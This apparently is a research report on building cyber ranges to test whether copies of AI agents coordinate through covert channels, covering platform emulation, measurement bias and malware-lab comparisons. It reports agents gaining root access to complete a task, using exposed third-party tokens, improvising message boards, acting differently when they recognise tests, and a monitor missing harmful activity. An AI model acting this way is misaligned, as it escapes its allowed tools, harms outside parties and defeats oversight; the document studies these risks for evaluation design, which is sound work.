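TheAgentCompany likewise runs code to prepare the environment for each task. Xu and colleagues tested one multi-agent system, OWL RolePlay, in which a main agent delegates browsing to a helper. With GPT-4o, it completed 4.0% of tasks, compared with 8.6% for a single agent in a different framework. The helper often failed to continue from where earlier work had stopped. These are old models, and the main agent already had a way to instruct its helper, so the result is weak evidence about whether independent agents would find each other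 on the company's chat server.

A tester could turn either benchmark into a coordination test by starting one server, giving each copy its own account, and waiting to reset the server until every copy has finished.

### Four levels of imitation

Platform imitations range from a downloaded page to a busy chat server with simulated people on it. The table compares four levels.

| | Static copy | Mocked interface | Full open-source platform | Platform with simulated users and moderators |
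|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Websites copied with *TopGen* | A page that reports every upload as successful | WebArena's forum and GitLab | TheAgentCompany's chat, with moderators added |
| Use as a channel | None, because agents can only read | None unless the mock stores what agents send | Messages and files last until the reset | The same, but others can reply, report or delete |
| Realism | Real content, frozen on one day | Correct responses to the requests the designer expected | Real software without active users | Closest to a public platform, if the users behave plausibly |
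| Main cost | Download time | Programming each response | Installation, data and computing power | Writing profiles and rules, and running the users' model |
| Repeatability | Very high | Very high | High with a full reset | Lower, because simulated users' replies vary |

The mocked upload in the table comes from *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025), a benchmark based on WebArena's GitLab. When an agent tries to upload a file or open an outside website, it reaches a page with a message that the action counts as successful. This works well for studying how agents explore an interface, but not for testing coordination, because no other agent could read the file.

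Static copies can include private conversations as well as web pages. In *SlackBench* (2026), agents are given simulated Slack conversations linked to code and documents, and must answer questions that require information from several of these sources. Agents did better when they could search exported files directly than when they used a tool interface. A tester who supplies a chat history as files may therefore overestimate how easily agents would find a message on the live service.

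For a coordination test, the full open-source platform is usually the lowest level worth building, because it stores what one agent writes and shows it to another. Installing the software is fairly easy, and restoring a WebArena site takes between a few seconds and a minute. Designing good tasks takes much longer. Xu and colleagues spent about 3,000 hours on TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task.

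Coding agents are making the sites easier to build. *WebHarbor* (2026) used them to rebuild 153 real websites as local copies, with people checking the results. *WebAnything* (2026) aims to do the same from just a web address, without manual work on each site, but warns that a builder's checks on its own work can miss differences from the original. With methods like these, a designer could give agents dozens of sites to meet on instead of one.

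### Missing functions

WebHarbor keeps costs down by including only the pages, data and functions that its planned tasks need. This suits a benchmark of those tasks but is poorly suited to studying coordination. Agents could leave each other notes in folder names, but nobody plans a task around that, so a builder following this rule would have no reason to make folder names work as they do in the original service.

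A missing function can also lead an agent to behave in ways the designer didn't want. OpenAI gives an example from the training of the research model that later drove the Hugging Face attack. An agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular time of last update, but the site's interface had no function for setting that time. The agent searched its surroundings, gained root access (full control of a machine) and used it to change the time. It then received a reward for completing the task.

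The designers had left out one small function, so the training rewarded the agent for breaking out of its assigned tools. OpenAI found that this type of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model. The example doesn't show how often agents respond to a missing function this way, and many presumably give up or report the problem. But it means a tester who sees an agent take over an emulated platform should first check whether the agent could have finished its task by ordinary means.

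The same check matters for coordination. OpenAI's agents started their first message board after running into tasks they couldn't complete, so a platform with missing functions could lead agents to improvise more channels than a complete one would, even though it gives them fewer places to create them.

### Small populations, ranking and moderation

WebArena's forum has 661,781 user accounts, but only agents post during a test, so an agent copy could recognize another copy's message from its date alone. The many old posts make the forum look realistic, but they don't make such messages any harder to recognize.

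Somulator shows posts in chronological order, while commercial platforms choose posts for each user. Bergh explains that an exercise has too few users, for too short a time, to produce the data a ranking system needs. On a quiet platform without ranking, a new post goes to the top of everyone's list and stays there for a while, which helps agents find a common location. On a commercial platform, the ranking system might show an agent's post to almost nobody, although another agent could still find it by searching for the right phrase.

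Open-source platforms come with tools for deleting posts and closing accounts, but a test range needs a moderator to use them. The designer can add one that follows simple rules or one that uses a language model to read the messages. The language-model moderator is more flexible, but its decisions are harder to reproduce. Xu et al. reduced a similar problem with their simulated coworkers by using the same version of one model throughout, which only works while the model's developer keeps that version available.

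Simulated users can also be too helpful. The simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany are there to answer the agent's questions, whereas strangers on a public platform might ignore an odd message, mock it or report it. A test platform whose users behaved like those colleagues would be friendlier to agents than the real one.

### More software to attack

Every platform in a range is another large program in which agents may find flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Artifactory, and a chat server or code host could fail in the same way. The risk grows over time because researchers use the same version of a program for years to keep results comparable, while other people discover and publish its flaws.

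Excessive permissions can cause trouble even without a flaw. *SkillWeaver* (2025) notes that whoever hosts WebArena has administrator access to the simulated websites and can read their source code. This access is convenient for researchers, but a coordination test would mean little if the agents had it too. In TheAgentCompany, an agent that couldn't find the right person on RocketChat renamed another user to match. Ordinary staff can't usually rename their colleagues, so the agent's account probably had more rights than it should. An agent with such rights could also pose as another copy, and account names would then no longer distinguish the copies.

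The designer can limit the damage by giving agents ordinary accounts and running each platform on a separate machine with no route to the systems that host the range. If an agent still takes over the chat server, the tester should report this separately from coordination, because the agent can then read every private message and change the records that the tester relies on.

### Filtered access to real services

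Some testers let agents use the real services through a filter instead of building imitations. The agents get real content, real users and every function, and the designer has much less to build. However, ranges are typically disconnected to prevent damage to live networks (Braje, 2016), and connecting agents to real services, even through a filter, gives up part of that protection.

OpenAI's WebCache was a filter of this kind, with central rules about what agents could fetch. On 13 May 2026, an agent with WebCache access used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token to search for a missing file. Later that month, other agents used exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face through WebCache. Neither the token owners nor Hugging Face had anything to do with OpenAI's training. The agents' use of link shorteners in July showed that blocking everything except page requests wouldn't have removed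 the risk.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Real-time Social Media Play* describes emergency exercises for human staff on real platforms such as Facebook, using special accounts whose posts only approved participants can see. The restriction mainly prevents the public from mistaking an exercise for a real emergency. It depends on participants staying within their group, which a tester of AI agents can't assume. Bergh rejected real platforms for Somulator because most prohibit fake accounts and could delete them and the training material during an exercise.

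A live service also changes between tests. *WebHarbor* started with 15 websites from WebVoyager, an older benchmark whose live-web results had become less reliable as the sites changed. For coordination tests, a safer compromise is to give agents downloaded copies of the pages they need to read and emulators for everything they might write to. The tester loses the variety of the real internet but doesn't put strangers' accounts at risk.

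### A specification for one chat platform

The following specification is for a public chat platform in a range with ten agent copies. The numbers are invented, and a designer imitating a particular service would use that service's actual numbers.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Location | A separate network inside the range, outside the fictional company under attack |
| Accounts | Ordinary rights only. In half of the trials each copy receives an account, and in the other half it has to sign up |
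| Limits | 2,000 characters per message, 30 messages a minute per account, files of up to 10 MB |
| Users | 200 simulated users who post about 2,000 messages a day in 40 public channels. Some need the platform for their work |
| Moderation | A moderator reviews reported messages and can delete them or suspend accounts. Separate trials use delays of one hour and one day, and no moderation |
| Logs | Every read, write and failed request, with the time and the copy responsible, on a machine that agents can't reach |
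| Reset | None until all ten copies have finished, then a full restoration before the next trial |

The channels and users make it harder for copies to find each other. If each copy picked one of the 40 channels at random and looked nowhere else, the expected number of connected ordered pairs would be 90/40, or about 2, instead of 90. Copies of the same model may well choose the same channel or use the search function, and the test would measure how much this helps them. If each copy posted 20 messages a day, the copies would write 200 of about 2,200 daily messages, or 9%, compared with all of them on an empty platform.

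The limits determine how much the copies can send. Leaving out file uploads would not stop agents from sharing programs, because one account sending 30 messages a minute could still send a million characters of program text in about 17 minutes. It would slow the agents down, but the missing function could also lead them to look for another way, as OpenAI's agent did.

Only the tester should see the full logs. The fictional company's defenders should see only what a network's owner can normally see of an encrypted connection. The moderator can read messages on the platform but doesn't know which machines the accounts belong to. The tester has both sets of records and can check afterwards which messages passed between copies.

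Simulated users should follow the same schedule in every trial, and any language model they run on should be the same version. Their replies will still vary once agents start talking to them, so the tester needs several trials at each setting. A few trials without simulated users would show how much the users affect the result.

The tester should make two checks before the first trial. The first is to post a message from one account, read it from another, restore the platform and confirm that the message has gone. The second is to have a person complete every task using only the functions that agents will have. Xu and colleagues required similar proof that each of their tasks could earn full marks, and this check would probably have caught the missing time setting in OpenAI's example. A tester who wants to see how agents behave when stuck can still include impossible tasks, but should choose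 them deliberately and report how many were used.

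## What a range result says about the internet

Suppose ten copies of an agent find each other through the file host on a range and start sharing their work. This run can establish that agents are able to build a command channel. It provides little evidence that they tend to build one, that they would choose a file host on the internet, or that a company's defenders would notice the channel.

### Ability, tendency, choice and detection

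One confirmed success is enough to show that agents can build a channel. Finding out whether they tend to do so unprompted requires measuring how often it happens over many runs and several kinds of task.

A range result can support a claim about what agents choose only if the agents had alternatives. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* criticises ranges for training people because they often have "artificially narrow action spaces", built to demonstrate one vulnerability. Agents on such a range can hardly show a preference. To support a claim about detection, a range needs defenders and enough ordinary traffic for them to make mistakes.

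The tests that AISI ran in July 2026 with open internet access support some of these claims better than others. One agent left messages on GitHub that later agents used, which shows that agents can coordinate this way. But AISI describes only one such offer to collaborate in 122 runs, of which 43 involved Mythos 5 and 35 involved GPT-5.6 Sol. That is too little evidence to estimate how likely either model is to make one. The agent picked GitHub when it could have used almost any public website, but a single choice can't show a preference. An alert exposed the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began, but the alert concerned unusual data transfers rather than the messages.

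### How each gap biases each claim

The table shows the likely effect of four common gaps in a range. "Overstated" means the range would make the claim look stronger than it is on the internet.

| What the range lacks | Agents can build a channel | Agents tend to build one | Agents would choose a given kind | Defenders would detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Understated | Usually understated, though agents may meet more often with only one place to try | Zero for the missing kinds, usually overstated for the others | Either way; overstated if the missing services are hard to block |
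| Sign-up barriers | Overstated | Overstated | Overstated for services that really ask for payment or identity | Understated, because no failed sign-ups give agents away |
| Background traffic and users | Overstated, because agents easily recognise each other's messages | Overstated for the same reason | Overstated for public places where strangers would interfere | Overstated, because there are few false alarms |
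| Defenders | Overstated for channels that have to last | Overstated if agents would hold back under observation | Overstated for conspicuous services | Not measurable |

Sign-up barriers can change which services a model uses. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real companies' systems during cyber tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 needed an email address but couldn't pay for the phone number required to register one, so it switched to a free email provider. It used the new address to open an account on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. On a range without the phone number requirement, a tester would have recorded a different choice of email provider.

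Two errors in the same column can push a result in opposite directions, but they cancel only if they are the same size. Suppose agents on the internet would build a channel in 30% of runs. If missing services halve that rate and missing barriers triple it, the rate on the range will be 45%. If missing barriers instead raise it by a fifth, the rate will be 18%. A tester who has measured neither effect can't tell whether the range overstates or understates the real rate.

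Errors in a range result can cancel out in the overall rate of coordination but still distort the share of channels on each type of service. Suppose that on the internet, agents would use chat for 40% of their channels, file hosts for 30% and code hosts for 30%. If a range has no chat platform and the agents spread evenly over the other two, file hosts and code hosts would each account for 50%, even if the overall rate were exactly right.

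### Reweighting a range result

When agents use services in different proportions on a range and on the internet, a tester can correct for the difference by weighting each type of service by its share of use on the internet:

Y = Σₛ w(s) × y(s).

Here y(s) is the outcome for service type s on the range, such as the share of channels that defenders miss. The weight w(s) is that type's share of all channels on the internet, and the weights add up to 1. Y is the estimate for the whole internet.

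Suppose file hosts make up 40% of use on the internet and chat platforms 20%, and the tester has no results for the remaining 40%. Defenders on the range miss 15% of channels on file hosts and 60% of those on chat platforms. The tested types contribute

0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18,

so defenders miss 18 of every 100 channels through these two types alone. As these types make up 60% of use, defenders miss an average of 30% of the channels on them.

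Defenders might miss none or all of the channels in the untested 40%, so the overall share they miss could be anywhere from 18% to 58% (18% + 40%). The gap between these limits always equals the untested share, so testing more types of service would narrow it, but repeating the same tests would not.

An unweighted average could mislead even about the tested types. If chat had no sign-up check on the range and carried 80% of the channels there, defenders would miss 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 60% = 51% overall, compared with 30% when the types are weighted by their proportions on the internet.

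The weights are the hardest part to obtain. The best figures cover human attackers, such as Fuller and colleagues' count of the dead drop resolvers that malware uses. The evidence on AI agents is limited to a few incidents, mostly involving one developer's models. If the tested types' share of use could be anything from 40% to 80%, and defenders still missed 30% of the channels on them, the limits on the overall share of channels missed would widen to 12% and 72%.

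The formula also assumes that each type of service gives the same outcome on the range as on the internet. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly that assumption can fail. The study tested detectors that use a program's behavior to classify it as malicious or not. Such detectors caught about 95% of malware on recordings from sandboxes, with a false-positive rate of 1%, but detectors trained in sandboxes caught about 17% on recordings from real users' computers.

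Part of the drop came from the mix of programs. On a real computer, simpler checks deal with the easy cases first, so these detectors face mainly the hard ones. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix to allow for this, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%. The formula makes this kind of correction, but the estimate would still have been about 60% when the real figure was 17%.

The rest of the drop came largely from differences between recordings made in sandboxes and those made on real computers. Some malware stops when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short recording. The detectors learned to treat short recordings as a sign of malware, and that rule failed on real computers, where the same malware kept running. Detectors trained on recordings from real computers did better, at about 49%. Similarly, someone testing agent channels would learn more from a few measurements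 on a real company's network than from weighting range results more carefully.

### How containment changes malware

Researchers have long studied malware in closed laboratories, and they face much the same dilemma as testers of AI agents. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, describe a "farm" of infected machines that they ran for six years with a tightly controlled internet connection. They write that malware in full isolation "will almost surely fail to operate as intended", because it can't contact the servers that give it data and instructions.

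Imitation services caused subtler failures. The farm sent the malware's spam to a mock mail server so none of it reached real people. Machines infected with one spam program, Waledac, stopped working because the mock server didn't send the greeting Google's mail server would have sent. Kreibich and colleagues then made the mock server fetch the real greeting from each intended destination and pass it on.

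In other cases, infected machines made many connections but never sent a message, because the mock server followed the official mail standard more strictly than the malware did. Counting connections alone would have suggested that everything was working. A mock file host that discards uploads could mislead a tester in the same way.

Deng, Shi and Mirkovic (2017), in *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm*, measured the effect of containment. They ran 2,994 malware samples for five minutes each in full isolation and again with limited internet access. In the second condition, they let web requests and name lookups through, used imitation services to answer email, file transfers and connection tests, and blocked everything else. Of the 1,737 samples that showed any network activity, 1,354 (78%) produced more network flows with limited access than in isolation.

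Deng and colleagues call these samples "environment-sensitive", but a higher count of flows doesn't mean that the malware recognised the laboratory, because a program that gets an answer to its first request often sends another. Whatever the reason, the finding shows that a closed network hides a good deal of activity.

Some of the 1,257 samples that showed no network activity might also have become active if they had run for longer than five minutes. On Kreibich and colleagues' farm, nine of 66 worms took more than three minutes on average to spread to the next machine, and the slowest took almost eight.

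Malware also behaves differently from one real computer to another. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues analysed 7.6 million recordings of programs running on 5.4 million Windows computers in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*. The number of actions varied much more across computers for malware than for harmless programs. For the median malware sample, the longest quarter of recordings had at least 59 more actions than the shortest quarter, compared with 8 for the median harmless program.

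One reason malware behaved differently across machines was their configuration. A worm called Ramnit performed a long series of extra actions only on vulnerable copies of Windows 7 where it lacked administrator rights. An analyst who ran it on a single machine would have either thought these actions typical or missed them entirely.

The study compares real computers with one another, not with sandboxes, and its data contain no network activity, so it can't show how much containment alters a command channel. It does show that a single environment, even a real one, is a poor sample.

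### How far malware is a fair comparison

Malware and AI agents both depend on outside services, and researchers confine both to protect other people. But most malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance. When Waledac didn't get the expected greeting, it stopped. An agent might read the error, try a different request or look for another service, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package server as a message board. Readers who apply the malware studies to agents may therefore overestimate how often a missing service stops agents from communicating. They may also underestimate how much it changes agents' behaviour, because an agent that can't use one service may do something its designers never considered.

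Malware and AI agents also react to test environments for different reasons. Malware authors add checks for sandboxes to keep analysts from studying their programs, and Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of malware evades sandboxes. Without being programmed to check, an agent may infer from its instructions and surroundings that it is in a test, and it may be wrong.

Malware researchers also have thousands of samples from many authors, while tests of agents usually involve a handful of models from a few companies, so testers can't assume that a figure such as 78% applies to agents. The malware results are better evidence that containment can have a large effect, and that testers have to measure it in each new setting.

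### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It asked each model to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

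The models' scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models, so current models may well do better. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

These scores depend partly on the method. Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 60% of transcripts from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, as tests when asked one question, and at least 95% of the same transcripts when asked another. Li and colleagues also found that real-use transcripts from Claude models looked more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models, whichever model was judging.

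The benchmark measures what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. What models write in their reasoning sets a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end.

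An agent that recognises a test can bias a range result in either direction. It may avoid leaving messages for other copies if it believes someone is watching, which would make the tendency look weaker. It may also leave them freely if it thinks nothing on the range is real and so sees no harm. *HarvestBench* (2026), a game that tests whether agents will avoid killing animals, gives an example of the first effect. When the researchers told a Claude Sonnet model that it was in an evaluation, its rate of killing animals fell from 19% to 10%. The same statement had no statistically significant effect on a Claude Haiku model.

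When the researchers said treatment of animals counted towards the score, both models' rates fell below 1%. The earlier statement had apparently left the models unsure what the test was about. Agents on a range might likewise recognise a cyber test without guessing that the tester is studying how copies communicate. In that case, recognition would distort the result less than the AUROC scores suggest.

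Anthropic's incidents show the opposite mistake. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Another model, an internal Anthropic research model, tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica.

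Anthropic then reran parts of these transcripts with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also much more likely to recognise that output came from a real system when Anthropic showed it that output without the rest of the transcript. A model's statements about being in a simulation are therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if it had believed the systems were real.

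In a later simulation of the same incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

The same confusion can affect automated monitors. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the activity as simulated. A monitor that dismisses activity this way would be correct on a range, so its false-alarm rate there might look better than it should, but it could miss dangerous activity on the internet.

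### The case for limited ranges

A tester could reasonably reply that a limited range is safe and repeatable, and that one success is enough to prove a capability. The safety argument is strong. Kreibich and colleagues found their machines on a blocklist after letting out one harmless-looking test email, although Deng and colleagues let some of their malware's traffic onto the internet for twelve weeks without an abuse complaint. AISI found that agents are harder to predict than malware.

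A single success on a range is also evidence of what agents can do on the internet, within limits. If copies of an agent can build a message board on a package server, they can still build one when they have more services. But the success is evidence only for the steps the agents did themselves, so if the tester supplied an account, it doesn't show that the agents could have opened one.

Negative results are much weaker evidence. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, a tester who made ten runs would see no such action 43% of the time (0.918¹⁰). One agent offered to collaborate in 122 runs, a rate of about 0.8%, and at that rate 85% of tests with 20 runs would miss such an offer. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the runs weren't independent, since later agents found the messages. Still, 20 runs in which no channel appeared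 would be compatible with what AISI saw.

If no channel appears in 20 independent runs, the result shows only that the true rate is probably below 15% (3/20, by the rule of thumb for events that were never observed). With 300 runs, the limit falls to 1%. Both limits apply only to the services on that range. If agents would have coordinated through a chat platform and the range has none, even 300 runs without a channel can't show how often they would have done so.

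Agents may also fail to coordinate because they have no reason to. Anthropic reports that its models did not try to coordinate with other agents in any of its four incidents, but each run involved a single instance working alone, so the incidents are weak evidence about what the same models would do if they noticed other copies. Most agents on OpenAI's message board were stuck on their tasks, so a range with only easy tasks might have produced no board.

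A limited range is therefore well suited to showing that a danger exists. But a developer who wants to argue that its agents won't coordinate needs a negative result, and missing services seriously weaken that evidence.

### A design that varies the inventory

A tester can learn more from the same range by changing which services it offers. The first step is to publish a list of the services, grouped by what they let agents do, that states which sign-up checks apply to each and whether real or simulated users are present. Other researchers can then see which results apply to a service with a different name but the same functions.

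The tester then adds or removes one service at a time and repeats the runs. Kreibich and colleagues developed the rules for their malware farm in a similar way. They first blocked all outside contact and sent the malware's traffic to a server that accepted anything but gave no meaningful reply. From what the malware tried to send, they worked out which traffic was safe and necessary, allowed only that, and ran the malware again.

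Agents' requests for absent services would be equally useful. If many copies try to reach a chat platform that the range doesn't have, the tester learns something about which services they prefer without connecting them to a real one. But the attempts are only a rough guide, because an agent might give up on a real service after finding that it had to register.

The invented results below come from a range with a package server, a chat platform and a file host. They show the share of runs in which copies coordinated successfully, grouped by the service that carried most of their messages.

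| Services available | Runs with coordination | Mainly package server | Mainly chat | Mainly file host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 36% | 15% | 9% |
| No package server | 50% | – | 32% | 18% |
| No chat | 58% | 45% | – | 13% |
| No file host | 40% | 27% | 13% | – |

Agents use the package server most when all three services are available, but removing it lowers coordination by only 10 percentage points because most of the agents move to chat or the file host. Removing the file host lowers coordination by 20 points, although few runs relied on it for messages. Agents in the other runs may have met elsewhere but needed the file host to share their tools. A tester who published only the first row would have ranked the services by popularity and missed the larger effect of removing the file host.

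Differences of this size take many runs to confirm. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a tester would need about 97 runs per row to detect a fall from 60% to 40%, and almost 390 to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. At ten copies per run, the smaller design needs 3,880 copies. If each copy cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy, $168, the total would be about $650,000. Shorter tasks would cut the cost but also give agents less time to find each other.

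Removing one service at a time can miss combinations of services, such as the outside storage account and the Artifactory server that OpenAI's agents used together in July. Three services can be combined in eight ways, counting the case with none, so testing them all would take twice as many runs as the table's four rows require.

The tester should also vary the test environment. Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend running malware on three to seven machines, depending on what the analyst wants to capture, and again three or four weeks later. They found that using different machines revealed more than running the malware on different days. These numbers may not suit AI agents, but testing agents on several network layouts and sets of tasks would probably reveal more than repeating one setup many times.

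A tester can measure the effect of recognising a test by telling half of the groups that they are being evaluated and saying nothing about it to the others, as *HarvestBench* did. If the two halves coordinate equally often, that is some reassurance, though agents in both may have recognised the test anyway.

Published inventories would also let research groups combine their results. If one group has tested services that make up 60% of use on the internet and another has tested a further 20%, the untested share falls from 40% to 20%, and the range of possible answers halves. The groups would need to use the same model and similar tasks, because otherwise a difference in results between two services might come from the agents or tasks.
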